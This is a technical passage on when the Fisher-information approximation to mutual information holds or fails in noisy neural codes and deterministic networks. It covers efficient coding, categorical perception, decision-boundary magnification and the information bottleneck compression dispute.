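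Numerical integration gives 3.34 bits for the same neuron. The difference arises at the two ends of the range. When x is close to 1, for example, the upper limit of 1 cuts off part of the Gaussian posterior, leaving less uncertainty than the full Gaussian used in the formula. Halving the noise raises the formula's estimate by one bit and roughly halves its error. With ten times the noise, σ = 0.5, the formula gives −0.05 bits, although mutual information is never negative.

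### What the formula assumes

The derivation uses derivatives, so x must be continuous, and both p(r|x) and p(x) must be smooth at almost every input. Discrete inputs need a different method. The derivation also assumes that the second derivatives of the log-likelihood stay close to their average. Huang and Zhang divide the second derivative by the number of neurons, N, and require the variance of the result to shrink at least as fast as 1/N. Independent noise meets this condition if each neuron's derivatives have bounded averages, and some kinds of correlated noise meet it too. Other correlations prevent F from growing in proportion to N, and then the posterior may stay wide however many neurons respond.

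F must also be invertible. A single zero eigenvalue makes det F zero and the estimate minus infinity, so the formula can't apply to a hidden layer with fewer units than input dimensions unless x is restricted to fewer dimensions.

The posterior must have only one peak. A tuning curve that rises and then falls violates this assumption, because one response fits two separate inputs and F measures only the width of each peak. Huang and Zhang's version allows some responses to leave appreciable probability outside the neighbourhood of the true input, but the probability of such responses must fall faster than 1/N as the population size N grows.

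Finally, p(x) must be nearly flat across the width of the posterior, because the derivation ignores the slope and curvature of p(x). A linear neuron with Gaussian noise and Gaussian inputs shows how much error this can cause. The exact mutual information is ½ log(1 + λ), where λ is F times the input variance s², and the approximation is ½ log λ. For the neuron with F = 16 and inputs with a standard deviation of 10, λ is 1,600 and the two agree to within 0.0005 bits. At λ = 1, the exact value is half a bit, but the approximation gives zero. With several input components, λ must be well above 1 in every direction, not just the leading ones.

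The number of neurons needed for the approximation to be accurate depends on the code. *Fisher and Shannon Information in Finite Neural Populations* (2012) reports that estimates are accurate for populations of about 100 neurons, even with realistic variability and correlated noise, but that Fisher information can be misleading below about 50. With a single neuron, the noise must be Gaussian as well as weak, or the posterior will not be Gaussian. In *Mutual information, Fisher information, and Efficient coding*, Wei and Stocker (2016) therefore treat the formula as an approximation, though many researchers had taken it to be a lower bound. Azeglio and colleagues' multi-scale Fisher metric gives an exact identity instead by adding up sensitivity at every scale.

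### Efficient coding

According to the efficient coding hypothesis, sensory neurons use limited resources to carry as much information as possible about the inputs that an animal usually meets. The approximation turns this hypothesis into a prediction about F. For a one-dimensional input, the only term that depends on the neurons is E[log √F(x)]. Neurons can't be highly sensitive everywhere, so the theory fixes the total L = ∫√F(x) dx, which is the length of the whole input range under the Fisher metric. The function q(x) = √F(x)/L then integrates to 1, like a probability density, and the formula becomes

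I(r; x) ≈ log L − ½ log 2πe − KL(p, q)

The KL divergence is zero only when q equals p, so the best code has √F(x) = L p(x) and is most sensitive where inputs are most common.

For the straight tuning curve, √F is 20 over a range of width 2, so L = 40. Keeping √F constant is the best allocation for evenly spread inputs. If 80% of the inputs were negative, spread evenly within each half of the range, the same neuron would carry about 3.00 bits. Raising √F to 32 for negative inputs and lowering it to 8 for positive ones would keep L at 40 and restore the information to 3.27 bits. With constant Gaussian noise, √F is proportional to the slope of the tuning curve, so the curve should be four times as steep for negative inputs, which are four times as common. An observer who reaches the limit set by F should then be able to detect differences a quarter as large among negative inputs as among positive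 ones.

Wei and Stocker derived this match between √F and the input density without assuming a particular shape for the tuning curves. They report that it explains tuning measured in cortical populations that earlier efficient-coding models, which did assume particular shapes, could not account for. Human judgements of orientation are also consistent with the match. *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* estimates F from an experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues, in which people saw a tilted pattern for one of five durations, from 20 to 1,000 milliseconds, and then reproduced its orientation. At every duration, the estimated F was higher near vertical and horizontal, the most common orientations in natural scenes.

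Evidence of this kind doesn't show that neurons maximise information. Earlier work had derived a law relating biases in people's perception to their ability to discriminate from codes that maximise mutual information. In *Power-law efficient neural codes provide general link between perceptual bias and discriminability*, Morais and Pillow showed that the same law follows from a much larger family of codes, in which F is proportional to some power of the input density. Data that fit the law therefore can't show which code in the family neurons use.

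*Endogenous precision of the number sense* reports experiments on the perception of number that contradict the simplest version of the theory. In that version, if inputs are spread evenly over a range of width w, the best √F is L/w, so people's imprecision should grow in proportion to w, whatever the task. The paper instead proposes a model that also optimises the number of noisy signals the observer collects. In an estimation task, the best number of signals is proportional to w, so F is proportional to w/w² = 1/w and imprecision grows only as √w.

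The prediction is also much weaker when the input has more than one component. The approximation depends on F only through its determinant, so the input density can determine at most the product of the eigenvalues at each input. Matrices with the same determinant can have entirely different eigenvectors, so the theory does not determine the eigenvectors without further constraints.

### Information about categories

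A classifier needs to preserve the class y, and it can discard differences between inputs that don't help to identify the class. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal derived an approximation for this case. They assume that the inputs vary along a small number of underlying features. With a single feature x, the information that a hidden layer carries about the class is

I(y; r) ≈ I(y; x) − ½ E[F_cat(x)/F_code(x)]

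F_code is the Fisher information of the hidden layer's noisy response. F_cat, the categorical Fisher information, is computed from the true class probabilities: F_cat(x) = Σ_y P′(y|x)²/P(y|x), where P′ is the derivative of P with respect to x. It is large where a small change in x makes a class much more or less likely.

The correction follows from the quadratic approximation to KL divergence. Estimating x from a response r leaves an error ε with variance about 1/F_code. The KL divergence between the class probabilities at x and at x + ε is about ½ F_cat ε², and averaging over ε gives ½ F_cat/F_code. Averaging this over inputs gives the class information lost between x and r. With several features, the ratio becomes the trace of F_cat F_code⁻¹. The derivation again needs a sharply peaked posterior and an invertible F_code, and it assumes far more units than features.

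As the noise shrinks, I(r; x) grows without limit, but I(y; r) levels off at I(y; x), which can't exceed the log of the number of classes. Extra sensitivity therefore adds little to I(y; r) once the layer resolves x finely enough to identify the class.

For example, take two equally common classes with Gaussian distributions centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. F_cat is 4 at the class boundary, x = 0, and about 0.005 at either centre. If F_code is 100 everywhere, the code loses an average of ½ × 4/100 = 0.02 nats of class information for an input at the boundary, about 750 times as much as for an input at a centre. If the system has to identify the class, the code that loses the least class information, under the same limit on ∫√F as in efficient coding, has √F_code proportional to the cube root of p(x) F_cat(x). This makes it nearly six times as sensitive at the boundary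 as at the centres. If the system has to identify the input itself, the code that carries the most information about x has √F_code proportional to p(x), which makes it 3.7 times as sensitive at the centres as at the boundary.

The cube root is specific to that limit. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that an information-theoretic constraint leads to F_code = F_cat and that other constraints lead to other relationships. In general, the metric should expand near class boundaries, where F_cat is large, so that a small step there changes the response more than an equal step well inside a class. People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call categorical perception. They can tell two stimuli apart more easily when the stimuli belong to different categories.

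The cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of a classifier's error, provides the link to trained networks. Its average over the data and the noise is a constant plus two nonnegative terms. One is the class information in the original input that is missing from the hidden layer. The other measures how far the network's output probabilities are from the best estimate of the class that r allows. Reaching the lowest possible loss therefore requires the hidden layers to keep as much class information as they can. This argument concerns the full data distribution, but real networks learn from a finite sample, so experiments are needed to test whether their metrics expand in the predicted places.

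Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal first tested the prediction on three Gaussian classes in a plane. Their network had two hidden layers of 32 units, with noise added to the second. After training, the largest eigenvalue of F_code was highest along the boundaries between classes, and its eigenvector was perpendicular to them. The second eigenvalue shrank relative to the first during training, except where all three classes overlapped. F_cat has the same structure, so in this example the leading eigenvector of F_code points along the direction that matters most for the class.

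Their test on MNIST was narrower. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and gradually turned a 4 into a 9 over a sequence of 31 images. To keep the intermediate images looking like digits, they interpolated in the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode images in a few numbers and then reconstruct them. F_code along the sequence peaked where the predicted class changed from 4 to 9. A sequence from 1 to 7 gave the same result, as did a network with four hidden layers. Each sequence follows only one path through the 784-dimensional input space, so these measurements show that the metric expands along that path, but not whether its leading eigenvectors point across the boundary, as they did in the plane.

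The shape of the noise makes little difference to this prediction in the simplest cases. For one neuron with weak non-Gaussian noise, the loss of class information is larger than ½ F_cat/F_code by a constant factor, which does not change where the metric should expand. But when noise is correlated between units, its structure affects the optimal code.

### Magnification near decision boundaries

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, found a similar expansion in larger networks without adding noise. They used the Euclidean distance between hidden-layer activations, which gives the matrix DᵀD, and calculated √det(DᵀD), the factor by which the layer magnifies a small volume of input space. If each unit has independent noise of equal variance, the logarithm of this factor is ½ log det F plus a constant. The approximation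 for I(r; x) averages the same ½ log det F over inputs.

The idea goes back to 1999, when Amari and Wu proposed improving support vector machines, an older type of classifier, by expanding the space near their decision boundaries. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues asked whether neural networks learn to do this through ordinary training. They proved that before training, in an infinitely wide layer with random Gaussian weights, the magnification depends only on the length of the input vector, not on where the decision boundary lies. In networks trained to separate two classes of points along a wavy line, the magnification was highest near the peaks of the line.

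For images, they blended pairs of pictures pixel by pixel and measured the magnification along the path from one to the other. In a network trained on MNIST, the magnification rose near the middle of the path between a 7 and a 6, roughly where the predicted class changed. A 34-layer network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs showed the same pattern between a horse and a frog, and the contrast grew stronger in deeper layers. This network's last hidden layer has 512 units, fewer than the 3,072 pixel values in the input, so DᵀD has zero eigenvalues, and they multiplied only the nonzero ones.

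Two further results count against the explanation that the expansion occurs simply because the network is more sensitive to unfamiliar images, such as a blend of a horse and a frog. Blends of three correctly classified pictures from the same class were just as artificial but showed no such expansion, while blends that crossed an incorrect decision boundary did. On MNIST, ambiguous digits produced by a generative model also had higher average magnification than ordinary test images.

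Magnification near class boundaries is more informative in a hidden layer than in the output metric. Nayebi and Ganguli had earlier found that the output metric also expands near boundaries, but Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that correct classification more or less guarantees this, since the output probabilities have to change there. A hidden layer could in principle be equally sensitive everywhere and leave the final layer to separate the classes. The theory predicts expansion near boundaries in the hidden layers if their code preserves the class. A code that maximised information about the images themselves would be most sensitive where images are common, which is usually not at a boundary. These measurements show where the space expands but not in which direction, because the determinant combines all the eigenvalues.

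This effect can also appear in networks trained without class labels. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues studied Barlow Twins, which trains a network on unlabeled images, and fitted a linear classifier to the network's features. The features magnified areas near the classifier's boundaries. Networks trained with SimCLR, which also uses no labels, showed no clear pattern. The researchers suggest that because SimCLR rescales its feature vectors to a standard length, Euclidean distance between the vectors before rescaling may be the wrong measure. If so, a Fisher metric that assumes equal, independent noise in every unit would use the wrong noise model for that network.

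## Where the approximation fails in noisy neural codes

The small-noise approximation replaces the posterior with a narrow Gaussian of covariance F⁻¹. In noisy codes, the posterior can differ from this Gaussian in several ways. For simple codes, one can calculate the exact mutual information to find the size of the error.

### Noise as large as the spread of the inputs

A linear neuron with Gaussian noise and Gaussian inputs is the easiest code to check, because its posterior is Gaussian at every noise level. From here on, λ is an ordinary eigenvalue of F (with one input component, F itself) and s² is the variance of the inputs along its eigenvector. Precisions (inverse variances) from independent sources add. The response contributes λ and the prior contributes 1/s², so the posterior variance is 1/(λ + 1/s²) and the information is ½ log₂(1 + λs²). The approximation leaves out the prior's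 contribution and gives ½ log₂(λs²).

At λs² = 100, the exact value is 3.329 bits and the approximation gives 3.322. At λs² = 0.1, the exact value is 0.069 bits, but the approximation gives −1.66 because it sets the posterior variance to 1/λ = 10s², while an observer who ignored the response would still have the prior variance of s².

When λs² is small, the exact information is about ½λs² nats, so it is proportional to F instead of growing with the logarithm of F. Del Prete, in *A replica free evaluation of the neuronal population information*, derived a similar law for populations of N model neurons. With large noise and few neurons, information grows in proportion to N/σ², so doubling the population doubles the information. In the small-noise regime, doubling the population adds only half a bit about a one-dimensional input. *Certain Relations between Mutual Information and Fidelity of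 Statistical Estimation* (2010) describes the link between mutual information and Fisher information as essentially local, meaning that it holds when either the response distribution or the input distribution is narrow, but not in between.

### Distant inputs with the same response

For the earlier neuron with tuning curve f(x) = x, noise σ = 0.05 and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the formula gives 3.27 bits and the exact value is 3.34. Folding the tuning curve in half, so that f(x) = |x|, changes the sign of the slope for negative inputs. F depends on the squared slope, so it is still 400 everywhere except at the kink, and the formula still gives 3.27 bits. But each response now fits two inputs, x and −x, so the exact information drops to 2.41 bits.

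Reducing the noise doesn't remove the error. At σ = 0.005 the formula gives 6.60 bits and the exact value is 5.61. The gap approaches one bit as the noise vanishes, because the neuron's response depends only on |x| and so carries no information about the sign of x.

For some purposes, the missing bit is the only information that matters. Bethge (2003) points out in *Codes and Goals of Neuronal Representations* that a single symmetric tuning curve, centred on the middle of the input range, cannot reduce the mean squared error of an estimate. Each response leaves two candidate inputs that are equally likely and equally far from the middle, so the best guess is always the middle, even if F is very large.

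More folds make the error larger. Bethge also considers a sawtooth neuron, whose average response climbs from zero to its maximum ω times across the range. F grows as ω², so the formula's estimate rises by log₂ ω bits, or 3 bits for ω = 8. The exact information is the same for every whole number ω, because changing ω changes where in the range each response occurs but not how often it occurs overall.

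A second neuron with a single rising curve can in principle show which tooth of the sawtooth curve the input is on, but only if its own noise is low enough. Bethge calculated the error for such a pair when the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and each neuron's average spike count is at most one. With ω = 10, F is 404, so the mean squared error would be about 1/404, or 0.0025, if the small-noise approximation held. But the smallest achievable error is above 0.06 for every ω ≥ 1. Ignoring both neurons and always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.083.

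### Sensitive directions in which inputs barely vary

Suppose an input has two independent Gaussian components and the response is linear with Gaussian noise. The first component has Fisher information λ = 10⁴ and variance s² = 10⁻⁶, and the second has λ = 1 and s² = 100. The leading eigenvector of F points along the first component, but the response carries only 0.007 bits about that component and 3.33 bits about the second.

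The formula also gets the total wrong. It gives 0 bits instead of 3.34, because the two values of λs² are 0.01 and 100 and their logarithms cancel. The direction with λs² = 0.01 should contribute almost nothing, but the formula subtracts 3.32 bits for it. Ranking the directions by λs², as the generalised eigenproblem does, restores the correct order.

A related problem arises when researchers use F(x) to compare inputs instead of directions. In *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*, Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025) require that the information assigned to individual inputs average to the mutual information. F(x) does not meet this requirement, because its link to mutual information is approximate and holds only in limits such as low noise. They conclude that F(x) cannot show how much each input contributes to the mutual information.

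### Short counting windows and small populations

The brain often has to work with very few spikes. *Optimal Population Coding, Revisited* (Berens, Ecker and colleagues, 2011) cites evidence that people can make perceptual decisions in less than 100 milliseconds, and possibly within 30 to 50. A cortical neuron may fire only a few spikes in that time, or none.

In *Optimal Short-Term Population Coding* (2002), Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik showed that the best width for a tuning curve depends on how long the observer can count spikes. The model in Bethge's thesis has 10 or 100 neurons with Gaussian tuning curves, spaced evenly along an input range of length 1. Spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and a neuron at the peak of its curve fires one spike per window on average. Bethge looked for the width that minimises the average of 1/F and the width that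 minimises the actual mean squared error of the best possible estimator.

| Neurons | Best width according to F | Actual best width | Smallest error according to F | Actual smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |

F is larger for narrow curves because their sides are steep. But with 100 neurons and a width of 0.004, the whole population fires only about one spike per window on average. In more than a third of windows it fires none, and the observer learns little about the input. Those windows alone contribute about 0.03 to the mean squared error, roughly 1,500 times the total error predicted from F. At the better width of 0.04, the population fires about ten spikes per window, and for inputs away from the ends of the range, only one window in 20,000 is empty. F does not reflect this difference. Doubling the counting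 window doubles F at every width, so the width that maximises F is the same for every window length.

Yarrow, Challis and Seriès found the approximation more accurate in *Fisher and Shannon Information in Finite Neural Populations*. They simulated between 4 and 256 neurons encoding a direction of motion, with tuning curves 30 degrees wide, peak rates of 50 spikes per second above a background of 10, and Gaussian noise whose variance was proportional to the mean count. They estimated the exact mutual information by random sampling. With a 30-millisecond window and a variance three times the mean, their noisiest setting, the approximation was off by only 3.5% for 50 neurons. With a 300-millisecond window, fewer than 20 neurons were enough for the same accuracy. Correlated noise slowed convergence, but its effect was much smaller than that of raising the noise level.

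The two results are compatible because Yarrow and colleagues kept the width fixed, while Bethge chose it to maximise F. Maximising F tends to select codes for which F is most misleading. The formula also loses its mathematical guarantee, because its derivation assumes that tuning curves stay the same as neurons are added, but the width that maximises F shrinks as 1/N. F then grows as N² while the number of neurons that respond to any one input stays the same.

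Berens and colleagues worked out how this affects an observer who must say which of two orientations appeared. In codes optimised for F, only about three neurons respond to any orientation, however large the population. If the two orientations are far apart, they activate separate groups of three, and the observer must tell from a few spikes which group is active against the background. The resulting error, which they call the pedestal error, depends on the counting time and does not shrink as the population grows, whereas the average error would be expected to fall as 1/N based on F.

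A similar reversal occurred with correlated noise. Measured by F, correlations that grow with the neurons' firing rates are better than equal correlations between all pairs. For the ideal observer of 100 neurons, they were better only with time windows longer than 100 to 200 milliseconds. Below 50 to 100 milliseconds, the rate-dependent correlations were worse than no correlations.

Noise can also change which inputs a neuron encodes best. F is always highest on the sides of a bell-shaped tuning curve, and exact measures of information agree when noise is low. But in a noisy population of four neurons, a neuron provides the most information about inputs at the peak of its curve, where F is near zero, because the observer can tell only whether the neuron is active. In simulations by Yarrow and colleagues, with a background firing rate of 5 spikes per second and a variance equal to the mean,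 the best-encoded inputs moved from the peak to the sides once the time window exceeded about 285 milliseconds. In populations of more than about 50 neurons, inputs on the sides were encoded best even with windows of 10 to 30 milliseconds.

### Thresholds and non-Gaussian noise

A neuron with a hard threshold can carry information even though F is zero almost everywhere. Suppose its average response is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, with σ = 0.05. The response reveals the sign of x almost perfectly, so it carries about 1 bit. But the tuning curve is flat on both sides of the threshold, so F is zero there and the formula gives minus infinity.

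Steps in tuning curves can also make F too large. Bethge studied 20 neurons whose tuning curves rise in a staircase of steep and flat sections, arranged so that at every input one neuron is on a steep section. F for this population is 20 times as high as for 20 smooth curves with the same overall shape, no matter how fine the steps are. But with short counting windows, the actual error is the same as for the smooth curves, because the noise hides the steps. The window needed to benefit from the steps grows roughly as the square of their number. F does not distinguish features of the tuning curve that are larger than the noise from those that are smaller. Deterministic networks built from many small linear pieces have the same problem.

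The shape of the noise matters too, even when the noise is very weak. Laplace noise, with density exp(−|n|/b)/(2b), has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. For a straight tuning curve of slope 1, F = 1/b². For the remaining uncertainty, the formula uses the entropy of a Gaussian with variance b², which is ½ log₂(2πe b²). The actual entropy of the noise is log₂(2eb), which is 0.40 bits larger, so the formula overstates the information by that amount however weak the noise is. Adding neurons reduces the error, because the product of many likelihoods approaches a Gaussian.

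### Why the formula is not a lower bound

Brunel and Nadal's 1998 derivation starts from an estimator x̂ with Gaussian errors and variance 1/F, the smallest that the Cramér-Rao bound allows. Computing x̂ from r cannot create information, so

I(r; x) ≥ I(x̂; x) = h(x̂) − E[½ log(2πe/F(x))]

Replacing h(x̂) with h(x) gives the small-noise formula. The inequality makes the formula look like a lower bound, but Yarrow and colleagues cite the same 1998 paper as proof that it is an upper bound.

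The argument does not establish a lower bound for every code, because an estimator with variance 1/F need not exist. If the best estimator is less precise, the formula can exceed the true information, as it does for Laplace noise and for the folded tuning curve. The formula isn't a general upper bound either. In the linear Gaussian channel, an estimator with variance 1/λ does exist, but its estimates have variance s² + 1/λ across inputs, while the inputs have variance s². Replacing h(x̂) with h(x) ignores this extra spread, so the formula is always too low for this channel. The shortfall is small when λs² is large, but it grows without limit as λs² approaches zero. In the simulations by Yarrow and colleagues, the formula usually gave a value above the exact information, but its value fell below the exact one, and even became negative, for four very noisy neurons with strong background activity.

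Wei and Stocker treat the formula as an approximation and found that it is an upper bound when the noise is small. This is because the error from the extra spread of the guesses disappears as the noise shrinks, while the error from the shape of the noise remains. The remaining error always has the same sign because, by Stam's inequality, Gaussian noise has the lowest entropy of all noise with a given Fisher information. Noise of any other shape therefore leaves more uncertainty than the formula gives.

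Fisher information can also give true upper bounds. Efroimovich's inequality replaces E[log F] in the formula with log(E[F] + J), where J is the average squared slope of log p(x). For Gaussian inputs, J = 1/s², and the bound equals the exact information of the linear Gaussian channel. For inputs spread evenly over a range with sharp ends, J is infinite, so the bound is useless. *Mutual Information Bounded by Fisher Information* (Górecki, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives an alternative that also works for some priors of this kind and applies it to quantum phase measurements.

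### Two corrections

Huang and Zhang keep the form of the formula but replace F(x) with

G(x) = F(x) − ∇² log p(x)

The added term is the curvature of the log prior. For Gaussian inputs with covariance C, it equals C⁻¹, the precision that the original formula leaves out, so the correction is exact for the linear Gaussian channel. The paper's example is a population of N neurons that all respond to the same direction a of a many-dimensional input. F has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the original formula gives an information of minus infinity. If the inputs have unit variance in every direction and the noise has unit variance, the corrected formula gives the exact information, ½ log(1 + N|a|²), which is 3.33 bits for 100 neurons and |a| = 1.

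This correction is most useful when the input is high-dimensional, the prior is smooth and single-peaked, and some eigenvalues of F are small or zero. It has no effect if the prior is flat, and it can fail if the prior has two peaks, because the curvature term is negative between them. For an equal mixture of Gaussians centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, the term is −3 at x = 0, so G is negative there unless F exceeds 3. Huang and Zhang's general conditions also require every eigenvalue of G to grow at least in proportion to N. A direction that doesn't affect the neurons' responses fails this condition. The correction is still exact in Huang and Zhang's example, but only because the channel is linear and Gaussian.

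Their later correction avoids derivatives altogether. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Approximations of Shannon Mutual Information for Discrete Variables*, compare each input x with every other possible input x′ through the KL divergence D(x, x′) between their response distributions:

I(r; x) ≈ −Eₓ log Eₓ′ exp(−D(x, x′)/e)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. The inner average measures how much of the input distribution is hard to distinguish from x. If only close neighbours are hard to distinguish, then D ≈ ½Fδ², the inner average is about p(x)√(2πe/F), and the expression reduces to the small-noise formula. The factor 1/e gives the right constant. If distant inputs produce the same response as x, D is zero for them too, so they correctly lower the estimate. The method also works for discrete inputs, such as faces or words.

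Applying both corrections to the examples above gives the following values in bits:

| Code | Exact | Small-noise formula | With prior curvature | With KL divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian, λs² = 100 | 3.33 | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.32 |
| Linear Gaussian, λs² = 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Linear Gaussian, λs² = 0.1 | 0.07 | −1.66 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Two components, λs² = 0.01 and 100 | 3.34 | 0 | 3.34 | 3.33 |
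| Straight curve, σ = 0.05 | 3.34 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Folded curve, σ = 0.05 | 2.41 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.39 |
| Hard threshold | 1 | −∞ | −∞ | 1 |

The KL version handles all of these codes reasonably well, but it is still a large-population approximation. For a single neuron with weak Laplace noise, it is 0.40 bits too low, while the original formula is too high by about the same amount. The KL version also takes more computation, since 1,000 discrete inputs require nearly a million divergences. It gives a single number for the whole code, so it does not replace the eigenvectors of F, which describe individual directions.

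### Fine discrimination

Despite these failures, F still measures, by definition, how detectable a very small change is from a known starting point. Kriegeskorte and Wei stress that F is only a local measure, but they still use it to bound thresholds in fine discrimination. In simulations by Berens and colleagues, the codes that maximised F did best at fine discrimination, even with a 10-millisecond window, but failed when the two orientations were far apart.

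F even gives the correct mutual information if the observer already knows that the input is one of two nearby values. In this narrow-input limit, information is proportional to F. Suppose the neuron with F = 400 receives either 0.50 or 0.51, with equal probability. The standard deviation of the input is then 0.005, and the information is about ½ × 400 × 0.005² = 0.005 nats.

Folding the tuning curve makes no difference in such a task. An observer choosing between 0.50 and 0.55 is right about 69% of the time with either the straight or the folded neuron. An observer choosing between 0.50 and −0.50 almost never errs with the straight neuron but can only guess with the folded one.

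## What goes wrong in deterministic, highly nonlinear networks

In a noisy neural code, the noise level is a property of the neurons, but a trained network usually runs without noise, so F has no scale until a researcher chooses one. Even then, F can be misleading if the network is strongly nonlinear, because its activations can bend sharply or level off over distances much smaller than the differences between real inputs.

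### Infinite mutual information

Without noise, the likelihood p(r|x) is a zero-width spike at f(x), so an observer can distinguish any two inputs that produce different activations, however close they are. As σ shrinks, F grows in proportion to 1/σ². The information carried by the neuron with f(x) = x grows by about one bit each time σ halves, and at σ = 0 the response contains every digit of x.

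Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that the mutual information between the input and every hidden layer of a deterministic network is infinite for almost all weights. The result assumes that the input distribution has a continuous part and that the activation function is never completely flat, as with tanh, the sigmoid or the leaky ReLU. It holds even for a layer with a single unit, so infinite information doesn't mean that the layer preserves everything about the input. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian inputs with equal variance, a unit that computes x₁ + x₂ carries infinite information about the pair but none about x₁ − x₂.

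Ordinary ReLU units are an exception because they have a flat part. Suppose the inputs lie either between 0 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 1, with equal probability. Two ReLU units produce an output that is constant except for a ramp from 0.45 to 0.55. The output takes only two values on these inputs, so it carries exactly 1 bit, and F is zero at each of them. If the ramp starts at 0.39 instead, it overlaps the data slightly and the information becomes infinite.

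For a finite dataset, the information is finite but no more useful, because training almost never changes it. As long as every input produces different activations, a layer carries log₂ N bits about N equally likely inputs, or 12 bits for 4,096 inputs.

### The dispute over compression

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning, which Tishby and Zaslavsky applied to deep networks in 2015, depends on measuring this quantity. It holds that a network learns to keep information about the class and discard other information about the input. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small tanh network on 4,096 binary patterns and reported that the information hidden layers carried about the input first rose and then fell. They proposed that the fall, which they called compression, explains why networks perform well on new data. To obtain finite values, they divided each unit's range into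 30 bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with tanh units, but with ReLU units the information only rose. They traced the difference to the bins, using a single unit that computes tanh(wx) for a Gaussian input x. If x has standard deviation 1 and there are 30 bins, the binned activation carries about 4.9 bits at w = 1 but only about 1.15 bits at w = 100, because nearly all activations then fall in the first or last bin. Without bins, the information is infinite at both weights, because tanh(wx) is invertible.

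Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that did compress, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck*. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression in ReLU networks. But the mutual information has no finite true value for any estimator to recover. Amjad and Geiger point out that such an estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information.

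Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the fall in the binned estimates reflected real clustering of the activations, not a loss of information. Training pulled the activations of inputs from the same class closer together, so more of them shared a bin when the bins were large. With smaller bins, the estimates for the original tanh network approached the full 12 bits throughout training.

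Lorenzen and colleagues computed the information exactly by training networks whose activations could take only a small number of values. The output layer compressed in every experiment. In tanh networks, the last hidden layer was the only hidden layer that compressed, and in ReLU networks no hidden layer did. So binning alone does not explain the original finding or the failure to reproduce it with ReLU. Exact values are still hard to obtain for larger networks. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) warns that estimates may be unreliable even in networks with two-valued activations, where the true information is finite. It also reports settings, including some networks trained on MNIST, in which more compression was associated with worse classification.

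Clustering depends on distances between activations, and so does F when every unit has equal noise. Mutual information by itself does not depend on them, because any invertible rearrangement of the activations leaves it unchanged. Amjad and Geiger give examples in which such a rearrangement makes the class much harder to read from the activations. Adding noise makes the distances matter, in a way that depends on the type of noise.

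### What F measures under each kind of noise

If a researcher adds Gaussian noise to a layer's activations only to measure them, F describes how well an outside observer with an imperfect instrument could detect a change in the input. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that many studies use noise in this way without putting it into the network. Saxe and colleagues object that the result is "somewhat arbitrary". Their example, which resembles the rescaled ReLU unit, is a family of linear networks that all compute the same function but have different mutual information once one adds noise to the hidden layers.

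Goldfeld and colleagues instead trained networks with Gaussian noise in every hidden layer. On MNIST, a network without noise made an average of 50 validation errors. It made 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 with 0.2, and about 2,200 with 0.5. Small amounts of noise therefore barely affect such a network's performance. But estimating the information requires more samples when there is less noise, so the researchers sometimes use more noise than is best for accuracy.

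F can be much larger when noise is added only at the layer being measured than when the network's own units are noisy. Suppose one unit has slope 1 and feeds a second unit with slope 10. With noise of σ = 0.1 only at the second unit, F there is 10²/0.1² = 10,000. If the first unit also has independent noise of the same size, the second unit amplifies that noise along with the signal. The total variance at the second unit becomes 0.01 × (1 + 100) = 1.01, and F falls to 100/1.01, or about 99. This is slightly below the value of 100 at the first unit, because later layers cannot recover information lost to earlier noise.

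**Rounding.** Computers store activations with limited precision, so every network loses a little information. But strictly, rounding does not give a usable F. A small step in the input usually leaves the stored value unchanged, which makes F zero, and the likelihood has no derivative where the stored value jumps. One can approximate rounding to steps of size Δ as noise with variance Δ²/12. For a standard 32-bit number between 1 and 2, Δ is about 0.00000012, so a unit with slope 1 has an F of about 8 × 10¹⁴. F then measures how many rounding steps the activation moves. Because the steps are larger for larger numbers, this approximation gives strongly active units more noise than weakly active ones. Lorenzen and colleagues had to use much coarser rounding because 32-bit precision may be too fine for any loss of information to show.

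**Uncertain weights.** Another option is to treat the weights as random, for example because training on a different sample would have produced different ones. F then measures whether an observer who knows only the distribution of the weights could tell two inputs apart. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this may avoid the problem of infinite information. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* recounts a proof by Achille and Soatto that the information in the weights limits the information in the activations.

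For a unit that computes r = wx, where w is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, F is 102/x², which predicts a detection threshold of about 0.1 at x = 1. But a trained network uses the same w for every input, so an observer who sees its responses to 1 and 1.001 can always tell which input was larger. F therefore describes a population of possible networks and can greatly underestimate how well one of them distinguishes inputs.

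The randomness can also come from the physical process that produces the input. In *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025) trained a deterministic network to estimate the horizontal position of a small shape from photographs taken in light so weak that camera noise dominated the images. Repeated photographs of the same position differ, so the activations differ too, and the Fisher information about position is finite in every layer.

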